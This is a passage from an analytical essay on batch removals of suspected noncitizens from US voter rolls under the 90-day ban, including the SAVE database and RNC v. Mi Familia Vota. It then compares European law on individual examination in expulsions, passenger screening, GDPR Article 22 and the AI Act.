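If the office sends the letter exactly 90 days before the election, it cancels the registration of a citizen who never sees the letter 55 days before the election. The Act lets states close registration 30 days before the election, which would leave her 25 days to notice the mistake and register again. If the office sends the letter 60 days before the election, it cancels her registration 25 days before, when registration may already have closed. She may then learn of the mistake at the polling station.

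Supporters of late removals answer that a voter removed by mistake can register again on election day in some states, or cast a provisional ballot, which officials count once they confirm she is eligible. But KERA News notes that more than half of the country does not offer same-day registration. A clerical error can also keep a provisional ballot from being counted.

A state can still check its roll under the ban by running the same comparison in the spring or after the election. The drawback of waiting is that some ineligible people whom a computer flags in August stay on the roll in November, unless an official examines their cases individually.

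### Database matches followed by letters

When a computer compares a whole voter roll with driver's licence records, the selection is systematic. But an official then writes to each flagged voter, who has a chance to answer. Republican officials in Arizona and Ohio argue that this makes their removals individualized, and that the ban therefore does not apply.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Arizona and California, rejected this argument in February 2025. Judge Ronald Gould wrote that Arizona's cancellations relied on comparisons with databases rather than on "individualized information or investigation", citing *Arcia v. Florida Secretary of State* (2014). In that case, the Eleventh Circuit held that the 90-day ban covers programmes to remove noncitizens but still allows states to make individualized removals.

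Gould's test is sensible because a letter gives the voter notice but does not establish anything about her. If she replies with a copy of her passport, someone looks at her case, but if she doesn't reply, the office removes her based on the same database match that put her on the list. Her silence is weak evidence that she is a noncitizen, just as an unreturned questionnaire was weak evidence against a Syrian's asylum claim. Removing everyone who fails to answer is therefore effectively batch clearance, even if an official signs each letter separately.

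Some citizens would struggle to answer the letter even if they read it. Latina Lista's *The Supreme Court Case That Could Do What the SAVE Act Couldn’t* (2026), an opinion piece, cites a national survey that found more than 9 per cent of voting-age citizens, about 21.3 million people, cannot readily get a document proving their citizenship.

An individual removal starts from information about one person. In Scott County, Iowa, officials cancelled 14 registrations after dismissals from jury service showed that the registrants were not citizens, according to Freedom Bunker's *One Noncitizen Voted 16 Times* (2026). Freedom Bunker is a partisan site, and its report is based on records that the Republican National Committee collected. An official would still have to check that the person had not become a citizen since the dismissal.

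A bulk search that leads to a real examination of each person is harder to classify. Maureen Edobor, a law professor at Washington and Lee University, asked KERA News whether a search that picks out thousands of voters by the same criteria is "really individualized". The Justice Department argued in June 2026, in a lawsuit over Georgia's voter data, that the ban would not stop a state from investigating and removing people individually after a federal tip. That seems right if an official consults each voter's own records and can decide to keep her on the roll, because then only the selection happens in bulk. But the ban applies to programmes according to their purpose, so a court could still hold that searching a whole roll to remove thousands of people is systematic, however carefully officials read the files.

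### Virginia's removals in 2024

On 7 August 2024, exactly 90 days before the presidential election, Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered the state's motor vehicle department to send election officials daily data on people who had ever indicated that they were not citizens. According to The Bulwark's *Supreme Court Lets Virginia Proceed with Flawed Purge of Voter Rolls* (2024), officials compared these records with the voter roll and required each person they matched to affirm their citizenship within 14 days. They removed about 1,600 people from the roll.

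The matches could be wrong for several reasons. Some citizens had ticked the wrong box in an online form, and some people had become citizens since they ticked it. Others shared a name with a noncitizen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court OKs Virginia GOP's last-minute bid to purge alleged noncitizens* (2024). ICE had the same problem when it matched students' names. Voting rights advocates soon found about two dozen long-standing lawful voters among those removed. They made up 1.5 per cent of the list, but the true share of citizens could be higher because nobody had established the citizenship of everyone on it. Judge Patricia Giles told a lawyer for Virginia that she was dealing with evidence, not beliefs, when he described the people removed as noncitizens.

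Giles ruled that the programme clearly violated the Act and ordered Virginia to restore the registrations. She noted that the state could still cancel the registration of anyone shown to be ineligible. The Fourth Circuit unanimously refused to lift her order. On 30 October, six days before the election, the Supreme Court voted six to three, without giving reasons, to set her order aside and let the removals continue.

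The Court gave no reasons for its order, so the order is weak evidence of how it reads the Act. The majority may have accepted Virginia's argument that the ban does not protect noncitizens, or it may have objected to a judge changing the voter roll so close to an election. Accounts differ on what Virginia argued. The Bulwark reports that the state did not dispute that its programme was systematic, while KERA News reports that one of the state's two main arguments was that the removals were individualized.

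Even so, Edobor said the order was "playing a huge role" in how far state officials were now willing to test the ban. In April 2026 Virginia settled the lawsuit and agreed to pause such removals in the 90 days before federal elections. Its new Democratic governor, Abigail Spanberger, issued an executive order to the same effect.

### Checking 67 million registrations

Virginia relied on its own licence records. Since 2025, states have also been able to check their whole rolls against a federal system, Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE). The government created SAVE in 1986 so that public agencies could look up an individual's immigration status, for example when that person applied for a benefit. After an executive order by President Trump, the Department of Homeland Security added the records of citizens born in the United States, connected the system to Social Security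 data and allowed bulk searches, according to Reichmann's *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms*. The Associated Press' *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship* (2026) reported that at least 25 states had used the expanded system to scan at least 67 million registrations by June 2026.

Scanning a roll is batch processing and does not remove anyone. But when a system checks tens of millions of registrations, even a very accurate one produces many false flags. If SAVE wrongly flagged only one registered citizen in 10,000, it would still flag about 6,700 citizens among 67 million registrations.

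Whether 6,700 is a lot depends on how many flags are correct, and noncitizens on the voter rolls are rare too. In Texas, for example, SAVE flagged 2,724 of more than 18 million registered voters as potential noncitizens, according to Click2Houston's *Judge blocks feds from using immigration database to check voter eligibility*. The table shows how many of those flags would be wrong at three assumed error rates.

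| Assumed rate of false flags | Among 67 million registrations | Among Texas's 18 million | Share of Texas's 2,724 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,700 | 1,800 | 66% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 1,340 | 360 | 13% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 670 | 180 | 7% |

Texas sent Travis County, which includes Austin, a list of 97 potential noncitizens. County officials found that about a quarter of them had registered through the state's driver's licence agency, and so had probably already shown proof of citizenship. They later confirmed that at least 11 of the 97 were citizens.

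If the same share of flags was wrong statewide, about 310 of the 2,724 flagged people were citizens. SAVE would then have wrongly flagged about one registered voter in 58,000, far fewer than in the first row of the table, but about one flagged voter in nine would have been a citizen. The real share could be higher, since the 11 includes only people the county could confirm were citizens. One county may not represent Texas, but hundreds of flagged people elsewhere in the state had also registered through the licence agency, so Travis County was probably not unusual.

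One likely source of these mistakes is outdated data. A person who got her Social Security number as an immigrant and later became a citizen may still appear in the federal records as a noncitizen. Outdated records affect naturalised citizens much more than people born in the country.

Texas counties wrote to the people on the list and cancelled the registration of anyone who did not answer within 30 days. At least one citizen lost her registration without knowing it. Travis County's check of how each person had registered shows that officials can catch some of these mistakes using records the state already holds. At 30 minutes per person, examining 97 cases would take about 49 hours and examining all 2,724 would take about 1,360 hours, which is manageable when spread over many counties and done well before an election.

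### League of Women Voters v. Department of Homeland Security

The League of Women Voters, a civic group, and its co-plaintiffs sued in Washington to block the overhaul of SAVE. On 22 June 2026, Judge Sooknanan, who had ruled for Mansi Reddy Bushireddy three months earlier, held the overhaul unlawful and blocked its use. She based the ruling on laws that protect personal data, not on the 90-day ban, but the errors influenced her. She wrote that officials had "haphazardly combined" the private information of millions of Americans, including citizenship data they knew was unreliable, and she cited the findings from Travis County.

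Michael Morley, a law professor at Florida State University, pointed out that without the overhaul, the government can still give states citizenship data, but the data may be less accurate because the government cannot use its best sources. This is a fair objection to the ruling as a remedy for false flags, since a better database would produce fewer of them. But an official still could not tell from the database which of the remaining flags were false.

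The government appealed. On 8 July, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emergency Motion for an Immediate Administrative Stay and Stay Pending Appeal* (2026) asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the ruling during the appeal. The court refused. *Appeals court rejects Trump administration effort to reinstate SAVE voter purge database* (2026), a press release by EPIC, one of the plaintiffs, quotes the court's concern about a risk "already borne out in Texas" that citizens might have to prove their citizenship or lose their registration.

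The government then asked the Supreme Court to suspend the ruling in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026). The Court did so on 25 September by six votes to three, as CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026) reported. The majority thought the government would probably win the appeal, because a 1996 statute lets the Department of Homeland Security request citizenship information from other agencies. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in dissent that the majority had considered only the harm to the government and disregarded the harm to lawful voters.

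The stay will last through the appeal and any Supreme Court review that follows, according to the Supreme Court's docket in *No. 26A308*. States can therefore use the expanded SAVE again, although no court has finally decided whether it is lawful.

This time the majority gave reasons, including the 90-day ban. It wrote that "that moratorium limits the potential impact" of bringing SAVE back before the midterms, but that the government should be able to use the system for "individualized inquiries", which the law still permitted. If the ban did not cover removals of noncitizens, it would do little to limit the impact of a database for finding them. The passage therefore suggests that the Court had not already accepted Virginia's argument in 2024. However, Mint's *Trump's voter verification system returns* reported that the Court also said it did not need to decide how far the ban reaches,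 so the passage is only weak evidence.

### Twenty thousand names in California

Three weeks later, the federal government tested the limits of what counts as an individual inquiry. On 13 October 2026 it sent California the names of about 20,000 registered voters it considered likely noncitizens and asked the state to review them within 48 hours. When California did not comply, the Justice Department sued on 15 October to have those voters' mail ballots set aside and not counted until their citizenship was verified. Setting aside a ballot leaves the voter's registration in place, but the voter faces a risk similar to that of removal.

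Even at five minutes each, reviewing 20,000 people takes about 1,670 hours. California would have needed more than 100 officials working on nothing else for two eight-hour days, while election offices were processing thousands of ballots a day. A review on that schedule could hardly have been more than a second database search.

Los Angeles County staff checked 200 of the records and found that 112 of the registrations were inactive or already cancelled and that more than 70 per cent of the people had never voted in California, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump DOJ Tries To Block 20,000 California Voters' Ballots Over Citizenship Claims*. Some appeared to have been born in the United States. The findings suggest that many of the people listed were unlikely to vote in the coming election, though they do not establish anyone's citizenship.

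The county's lawyer, Seth Waxman, told the Ninth Circuit that comparing 2.75 million expected mail ballots with the list would take 140,000 hours at three minutes per ballot (KSAT, *9th Circuit questions DOJ demand to set aside 20,000 California mail ballots*, 2026). That estimate may be too high, because software could presumably do most of the comparison. The slow part is finding out whether each person on the list is a citizen.

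The federal government's lawyer, Matthew Donnelly, argued that the harm from noncitizen votes is "irreversible and irrevocable". He had a point, since officials cannot trace a ballot to the voter once they have taken it out of its envelope. But an eligible voter who is wrongly kept from voting cannot get that vote back after the election either, and the 90-day ban protects only against this second mistake. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the government's appeal by two votes to one on 26 October, because the district judge, who had scheduled a hearing for the next day, had not yet had a fair chance to rule.

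### RNC v. Mi Familia Vota

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether the ban covers noncitizens. The case, *Republican National Committee v. Mi Familia Vota*, concerns the Arizona law with the 35-day letters. That law also requires officials to keep checking the roll and removing noncitizens during the last 90 days. (The Court will also consider whether Arizona may demand proof of citizenship from people who register on the state's form.) The RNC wants the Court to overturn the Ninth Circuit's ruling. The Justice Department supports the RNC, although it argued the opposite in the Virginia case in 2024.

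The U.S. Department of Justice builds its argument on a different part of the Act, which applies all year round:

1. A state may never remove "a registrant" from the roll except for one of five reasons: a request, a conviction, mental incapacity, death or a move. Being a noncitizen is not one of them.
2. If "registrant" included noncitizens who got onto the roll by mistake, no state could ever remove them, which would be absurd. The word must therefore mean someone who was properly registered. The Sixth Circuit took this view in *Bell v. Marinko* (2004).
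3. The 90-day ban concerns removals from "the official lists of eligible voters", which are the lists of registrants. Its "ineligible voters" must then be people who were eligible when they registered and later ceased to be, not people who were never eligible.

The department compares this with a rule that "any person ineligible to play" may not ride a university team's bus. Everyone would understand that the rule applies to suspended players and not to the coaches, who were never eligible to play.

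On the other side, some of the groups that sued maintain that a registrant is anyone who is registered, which leads to the absurdity in the second step. In *Arcia*, the Eleventh Circuit seemed to think courts could avoid that absurdity by making an unwritten exception for noncitizens. The Democratic National Committee accepts that noncitizens were never proper registrants but denies that this limits the 90-day ban, which refers to "ineligible voters" instead. It adds that the four exceptions cover every reason for removal except a move. Congress could have written the ban to protect only people who move, so the broader wording probably covers others too.

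The Justice Department replies that Congress added the exceptions late, as part of a compromise, and that broad wording would automatically cover any new ground for removal. Neither side can prove what the drafters intended. In the Virginia case, the Fourth Circuit called the state's version of the "never eligible" argument a "strained reading". *Supreme Court must preserve protections against last-minute purges, advocates warn* (Rivas, 2026) reports that voting rights groups told the Supreme Court in October that the argument misconstrues the law's text and purpose.

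The second step of the department's argument is strong, because Congress cannot have meant to keep noncitizens on the roll for ever. But the department's reading depends on whether a person was ever eligible, and a flag on a state's list cannot establish that. A naturalised citizen who registered properly is a registrant under any definition. Yet if the ban does not cover programmes aimed at noncitizens, a state could still remove her in October because of an outdated record. The department answers that removal programmes must be uniform and nondiscriminatory, and that she could go to court even in the last 90 days before the election, though that would be little help if she did not know that the state had removed her.

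The department also argues that citizenship resembles death or a conviction, which the exceptions cover, because it is a "durable and readily ascertainable legal status", unlike a person's address. This argument is unconvincing for noncitizens, because their status changes when they naturalise, and the errors in Texas and Virginia show that officials cannot always determine it easily. The department's argument about late registrations is better. The Act requires states to accept applications until 30 days before an election, on a federal form that does not require documents, so a noncitizen who registers in September may escape every permitted bulk check. Officials could still check these registrations individually, but a large state might receive too many.

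### How many unlawful votes the ban permits

The evidence on noncitizen voting shows a real but small problem. The RNC's records include a noncitizen in Yavapai County, Arizona, who had voted 16 times since 1990, and four in Brazos County, Texas, who had each voted in three elections. Freedom Bunker reports that a software error in New Jersey registered roughly 6,600 people who had stated that they were not citizens, and that fewer than 400 of them voted. Latina Lista cites a Brennan Center study of the 2016 election, which put suspected noncitizen votes at one in a million in the places it examined. It also notes that election officials in four states disputed a federal claim that their rolls contained 250,000 noncitizens.

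New Jersey's mistake is a hard case for the ban. A state that discovered such an error in September would have a reliable list of people who had themselves said they were not citizens, but on the Ninth Circuit's reading it could not remove them by list before November. It could still correct the error by examining each case individually, though this would take more staff time. At 30 minutes each, 6,600 cases would take 3,300 hours, or about four weeks for 20 officials.

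The two kinds of harm can also be roughly compared using the New Jersey and Travis County figures. Of 1,000 flagged voters, about 113 would be citizens at Travis County's rate, and the other 887 might be noncitizens. If 6 per cent of those 887 voted, as in New Jersey, the removals would prevent unlawful votes by about 53 people and put the 113 citizens at risk of losing their vote. If half of these citizens answered the letter in time, the other 56 or 57 would lose their registration, though not all of them would have voted.

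These numbers come from different states and from people who registered in different ways, so we cannot use them to tell which harm is larger. But the timing of a state's letters has little effect on how many noncitizens it removes and much more on how many citizens can recover their registration. A state that runs its list in May can prevent most of the same unlawful votes in November and give wrongly flagged citizens months to correct the error. This is the best argument for a ban tied to a date, and it holds for every flagged citizen, whatever "ineligible voters" means.

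The Supreme Court scheduled the argument for 8 December 2026, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Supreme Court to Weigh Arizona Proof-of-Citizenship Voting Rules* (2026). The case was undecided when News From The States published *US Supreme Court to weigh last-minute purges of suspected noncitizen voters* (2026) on 4 December, and a ruling is unlikely before 2027. If the RNC wins, the ban will protect few people other than those who seem to have moved, and states will be able to use lists to remove suspected noncitizens until election day. If it loses, states that act on a SAVE search in the last 90 days before an election will have to show that their removals are individualized, and courts will have to decide how much an official must do beyond sending a letter.

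## European rules that require each person to be examined

American courts have not yet decided how much an official must do, beyond sending a letter, before removing a voter. European law has faced similar questions about expelling foreigners, screening air passengers, and letting computers decide about people's loans and benefits. The answers differ enough that an official who signed a list of machine recommendations would clearly break the rule on air passengers, but not necessarily the others.

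### Identical orders and collective expulsion

Protocol 4 to the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits the "collective expulsion of aliens". The European Court of Human Rights treats an expulsion as collective if the state removes people as a group, whatever its size, without a reasonable and objective examination of each person's case.

*Čonka v. Belgium* (2002) concerned Slovak Roma whom police in Ghent had summoned to complete their asylum requests. According to the European Court of Human Rights' factsheet *Collective expulsions of aliens*, officers arrested them when they came, and Belgium expelled them to Slovakia. Belgium deported some 70 other Roma with the Čonka family. The expulsion orders were worded identically, and the only personal circumstance they mentioned was a stay of more than three months.

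Belgium replied that its asylum authorities had already considered the family's claims individually. That resembles the defence *Morgan* allows, in which subordinates examine a case before someone else signs. But the removal orders didn't refer to the asylum decisions, and the Court, by four votes to three, could not rule out that the expulsion was collective. Besides the identical wording, the evidence showed that politicians had announced such operations in advance, the police had summoned everyone at the same time, and the families had great difficulty reaching a lawyer.

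*Hirsi Jamaa v. Italy* (2012) was an easier case. Italian ships intercepted about 200 people who had left Libya by boat, took them aboard and returned them to Tripoli. The crews did not identify the passengers and had no interpreters or legal advisers aboard. The Court unanimously found a collective expulsion because nobody had examined any of the 24 applicants' circumstances.

### When a person has nothing to add

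*Khlaifia v. Italy* (2016) concerned three Tunisian men whom Italy detained for about ten days and then sent home under nearly identical orders. The Grand Chamber, which hears the Court's most important cases, ruled by 16 votes to one that this was not a collective expulsion.

The Grand Chamber reasoned that Protocol 4 requires that each person have a genuine and effective chance to argue against removal and that the authorities properly examine any arguments, but does not guarantee everyone a personal interview. Italy had identified the men and established their nationality. They had no valid travel documents and had not claimed to fear ill-treatment, which explained why their orders were so similar. Even at the hearing in Strasbourg, their lawyers could not name a reason the men should have been allowed to stay.

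This is close to Lord Reid's view in *British Oxygen* that an authority may apply a fixed rule as long as it listens to anyone with something new to say. It also explains why similar decisions need not be collective. If 50 people have overstayed and none offers a reason to remain, an honest examination of each case will lead to the same order for all of them.

Judge Serghides, who dissented, thought the interview indispensable. His objection has force because a man who has just crossed the sea may not know which facts matter legally, so officials may never learn that he has a reason to stay unless they ask. The majority's approach works only if he has a real opportunity to speak, so a court has to look at the interpreters, the information he received and the time he had.

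In *Asady and Others v. Slovakia* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a fairly thin examination. *Article 4 of Protocol No. 4*, a list of the Court's recent cases, describes it as the removal of a group of Afghans to Ukraine. Slovak police had interviewed each of them for about ten minutes, using an interpreter and standard questions, and the written records were nearly identical. The judges found no violation by four votes to three, partly because an interview may be short when the person says nothing that calls for further questions. The three dissenting judges found the procedure inadequate, even though ten minutes is 500 times the 1.2 seconds that ICE's division chief had for each student.

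An order addressed to one person can also decide someone else's case. In *Moustahi v. France* (2020), officials on the French island of Mayotte added two children, aged three and five, to an unrelated adult's removal order. The Court ruled that this was a collective expulsion because nobody had examined the children's own situation.

### The applicants' own conduct

The Grand Chamber created a larger exception in *N.D. and N.T. v. Spain* (2020). In August 2014, several hundred people tried to climb the fences around Melilla, a Spanish city on the North African coast. Spanish border guards handcuffed the two applicants, a Malian and an Ivorian, and returned them to Morocco without asking their names or giving them a chance to explain themselves.

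Under the *Khlaifia* test, Spain should have lost. The Grand Chamber instead asked whether Spain had offered a genuine and effective way to enter legally, such as applying at a border post, and whether the men had a good reason, for which Spain was responsible, not to use it. It found that Spain had offered one and that the men had no such reason. Because they had joined a large group that used force to cross, the court held that the lack of individual decisions was a consequence of their own unlawful conduct. dpa-AFX's *Menschenrechtsgerichtshof grenzt Schutz bei Pushbacks ein* (2026) summarises the ruling in the same way.

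This reasoning changes the question from what the official did to what the applicant could have done earlier. It gives people a reason to use legal routes, but its link to individual examination is weak. A man who climbs a fence may still have a good claim to protection, and the guards cannot judge that claim from the fact that he climbed. Spain's case also depended on whether people from sub-Saharan Africa could reach the border post from the Moroccan side, which the applicants disputed.

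Smaller panels of the Court found violations in both *Khlaifia* and *N.D. and N.T.* before the Grand Chamber reversed them on this point. Kamiński (2026), a Polish law professor and former ad hoc judge at the Court, wrote that the Grand Chamber's rulings had "reshaped" the standards on collective expulsion. He expected them to affect three then-pending cases about the border with Belarus.

### The Belarus rulings of November 2026

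From 2021, Belarus helped or forced large numbers of migrants to cross into Poland, Latvia and Lithuania to destabilise them. The three governments sent many people straight back. On 24 November 2026 the Grand Chamber ruled on complaints from Afghans, Iraqi Kurds and Cubans, who all said nobody had examined their requests for protection.

The Grand Chamber decided the complaints mainly under Article 3 of the Convention, which prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. The European Court of Human Rights' *Responding to Realities of Instrumentalisation of Migration at Belarus Border* (2026), its press release, explains that a state facing this kind of pressure need not find out whether Belarus offers a proper asylum procedure. Before removing people, however, it must detect two groups:

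- those who are evidently vulnerable, for example because of age, illness or disability, and
- those who can give a specific reason why being sent back would clearly put them in real and immediate danger of death or serious ill-treatment.

A person in the second group normally has to provide some evidence, though the Court will consider good reasons for not having it.

According to European Law Blog's *The Grand Chamber's Instrumentalisation Judgments*, the Court held that in this situation Protocol 4's ban on collective expulsion requires nothing beyond Article 3. Officers therefore must look at each person and respond to certain signs, but they don't have to examine every asylum claim.

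Lithuanian guards had returned the four Cubans six times in ten days. According to Kurier Wileński's *Litwa mówi o historycznym osiągnięciu. Jest wyrok EPTC ws. kryzysu* (2026), a report in Lithuania's Polish-language press, the Court found that officers had established their identity and country of origin each time. It held by 11 votes to six that returning them had not violated Article 3. As with ICE's lists of students, establishing who someone is does not settle the case, because a passport shows where they come from but not what may happen to them if they are sent back.

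Heri (2026) notes in *On Instrumentalizing Migration* that the Cubans later received refugee status and permanent residence in Lithuania. This outcome suggests that an ordinary examination could have led to protection. It does not prove that the Court misjudged the danger in Belarus, because refugee status depends on the danger in the country of origin.

The Court did find violations where the authorities had missed people in the two groups. Latvia had returned young children with their families, and Poland had returned an Afghan man despite the Court's interim order in his case. European Law Blog objects that people without a lawyer or interpreter will struggle to produce the evidence that would entitle them to a closer look. The Afghan man qualified only because of the Court's order, since his own evidence would not have been enough. A torture survivor with no visible injuries who reaches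 the border without help could easily go unnoticed.

The Court allowed Lithuania to send the four Cubans back after a limited check, but not to detain them under a general rule. Kurier Wileński reports that the Court found violations in Lithuania's 2022 procedure, which automatically restricted migrants' liberty for six months without individual decisions. Lithuania must pay each of the four €15,000.

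After *Khlaifia*, one official could probably sign 100 similar removal orders if everyone had been able to object and someone had dealt with the objections. She could not sign a list that came straight from a computer if nobody on it had been heard, unless the exception from *N.D. and N.T.* or the Belarus rulings applied. Protocol 4 does not restrict favourable decisions, so it does not prevent states from recognising refugees as a group.

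### Reviewing every match in passenger records

European Union law imposes a much more exact duty on officials who screen air passengers. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send booking records to a special unit in each member state. Computers compare the records with police databases and with criteria for identifying people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. An official must then review every match individually "by non-automated means" before the unit passes it to the police or another authority that may act on it.

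The Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg, which is separate from the human rights court in Strasbourg, explained this duty in case C-817/19 (2022). A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, had challenged Belgium's law on passenger records. The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly, partly because so many matches were wrong. In 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six people identified turned out, on individual review, to be false matches.

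According to a European Commission review of the directive, computers picked out 0.59 per cent of passengers in 2019, and the units passed on 0.11 per cent. For every million passengers, reviewers would therefore examine 5,900 matches, pass on 1,100 and drop 4,800. At ten minutes per match, checking them would take about 980 hours. Without these checks, the police would receive more than five times as many names, most of them belonging to people whom a reviewer would have cleared.

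These figures show that the reviewers had the power to reject a match and often used it. They don't show how accurate the reviewers were, since a dropped match may occasionally concern a real criminal and some of the 1,100 people whose matches were passed on will be innocent.

The Court also specified what the reviewers need and what they must do:

1. Each unit must give them clear rules and objective criteria, so that different officials treat similar matches alike.
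2. They must check whether the match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated search was discriminatory.
3. If the review does not produce grounds for reasonable suspicion, they must not pass the match on.
4. They must document the processing so that others can check whether it was lawful.

Authorities that receive a match must give the result of the human review priority over the computer's. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human intervention. If nobody can tell why the program picked out a passenger, it is hard for a reviewer to check the match or for the passenger to challenge it.

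Signing a list of matches would break this rule, even if every match later turned out to be correct. Clicking on each row without looking at the record would also break it in substance, since the official could not have checked what the Court requires. The judgment sets no minimum time for a review, so inspectors would have to compare the documentation with the time spent and the share of matches dropped to find out whether officials had actually examined the records.

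This duty covers only passenger records used against terrorism and serious crime, but the reasoning also suits other systems that produce many false positives. The passenger rules require the human check before any consequence, whereas HMRC moved its payroll check to after it had stopped the payments.

### When a signature does not count

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions of any kind that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article doesn't specify how much a human must do before a decision stops being solely automated.

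In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Lord Sales proposes the same standard. The housing official who approves 1,000 refusals may have the authority, but she has not considered the relevant data because she did not open the files that contain it.

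Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. The company said at least two employees had to agree before it deactivated an account. A Dutch district court accepted this as human involvement in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in 2023. It considered the employees' part little more than symbolic because Uber had not shown what their qualifications were or how they had assessed the drivers' cases.

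In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), also in 2023, the Court of Justice considered an earlier stage of the decision process. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman whose bank had refused her a loan asked the agency to explain her score, and it gave her only general information. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

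The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the customer would have to ask the bank for an explanation, but only SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score.

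For an agency that clears lists, adding a human at the end may therefore not take the program outside Article 22. If officials nearly always follow a flag that another body supplies, the flag itself may count as the decision. *SCHUFA* leaves open how strong the reliance has to be. The case concerned two separate organisations, and its reasoning could extend to a program and an official in the same office, but the judgment does not settle that.

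The share of recommendations that officials accept is also an ambiguous measure. If 970 of the 1,000 flags on the housing office's list are correct, a careful official who reads every file will accept 97 per cent of them, while one who reads nothing will accept 100 per cent. That difference could be hard to notice on a shorter list. To tell the two apart, the office could plant cases with known mistakes and see whether officials find them.

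### What regulators look for

In March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consulted on draft guidance about meaningful human intervention. The guidance covers the reviewer's working conditions as well as their formal powers. Time pressure, a lack of knowledge or a confusing screen can turn a review into a formality. The housing official has 1.2 seconds per case, so she would fail on time alone.

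The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, takes a similar view in its guidance on AI and data protection. Reviewers should actively check a recommendation, weigh it against other information and be able to go against it. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. The organisation therefore bears the burden of proof, as Uber did in the Amsterdam court, and would find it hard to meet with only a log of approvals.

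Under such tests, signing a list fairly clearly does not count as meaningful involvement. But Article 22 still permits solely automated decisions if the person explicitly consents, if a contract requires them, or if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards. A legislature can therefore allow an agency to decide cases without a human, as Germany does for many tax assessments, with random checks. An agency without such a law cannot make up for its absence by having an official click "approve all".

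Britain has loosened the rule further. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. That definition would probably cover the housing official's click. But the Act generally permits such decisions, as long as the organisation tells people about them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. Ministers can also specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

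In the housing office, tenants would thus get an individual examination only if they asked for it. If 5 per cent asked, the share of patients Cigna expected to appeal against a PxDx refusal, officials would read about 50 files. If wrongly flagged tenants were no more likely than the others to ask, those files would include only one or two of the 30 mistakes. They probably would be more likely to ask, but even if half of them did, ten times the assumed rate, the other 15 would wrongly lose their allowance.

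The British approach is more transparent. An office that admits a computer made the decision has to tell tenants so, and they then know that nobody has looked at their case, whereas a signature like those on Cigna's refusals suggests that somebody has. The approach also directs scarce staff time to people who dispute the result. Its weakness is that it gives the least protection to the people least able to notice or answer a letter.

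### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of "high-risk" AI to build systems that people can oversee effectively. This category includes many systems that public authorities use to decide on benefits, asylum and visas. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

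A screen that offered only "approve all" would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, because the official could not override individual recommendations. The design might comply if the developer added a link to each file and a button for rejecting one row, but the official could still ignore both and approve the whole list. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires her to open every file, although a regulator could argue that someone with 1.2 seconds per case lacks the support that Article 26 requires.

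The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring individual examination for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate, which removes the safeguard from some of the areas where a wrong match does the most harm.

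These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems with uses such as benefits and asylum, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, an applicant whose case an official clears from a list has to rely mainly on data protection law and ordinary administrative law.

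Even after those dates, the Act will probably not cover some systems that have caused trouble, such as Cigna's fixed list, PxDx, and Robodebt's averaging formula. Its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, applies to automated processing of personal data however simple the program is.

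## Should batch clearance be prohibited?

European law already forbids officials to pass on air passenger matches in batches, and Arizona comes close to forbidding insurers to refuse medical care that way. A general ban would extend the rule to every agency and insurer. No decision could become final unless someone with the file, the time and the power to decide differently had examined the case. The ban would have to require examination, not just separate signatures, because an official can sign each decision without opening a file.

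### The argument for a ban

The argument rests on four premises:

1. An agency owes each person an examination of her facts before it decides her case.
2. Signing a list does not provide that examination.
3. A softer duty of "adequate review" is hard to enforce, because an empty review leaves the same record as a real one.
4. An agency that chooses how many cases to open should open no more than it can examine.

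Examining each file helps the people it saves from a mistake. Engstrom and Ho, Stanford law professors who surveyed American federal agencies' use of AI, argue in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (2019) that it also has value when the result would have been right anyway. In deciding claims, they write, "process is the product". If officials merely ratify a machine's recommendations, the procedure may no longer treat claimants with dignity, even if the machine is accurate.

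An opponent of a ban can answer that most claimants care more about the right result than about who reached it. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 10 of 1,000 tenants, and officials who read every file wrongly refuse 30. Tenants who had to choose a procedure before knowing anything about their own cases would choose the program, and a ban meant to protect their dignity would lead to 20 more wrongful refusals. This objection succeeds if the agency can prove these error rates, but none of the agencies that cleared lists of people had done so.

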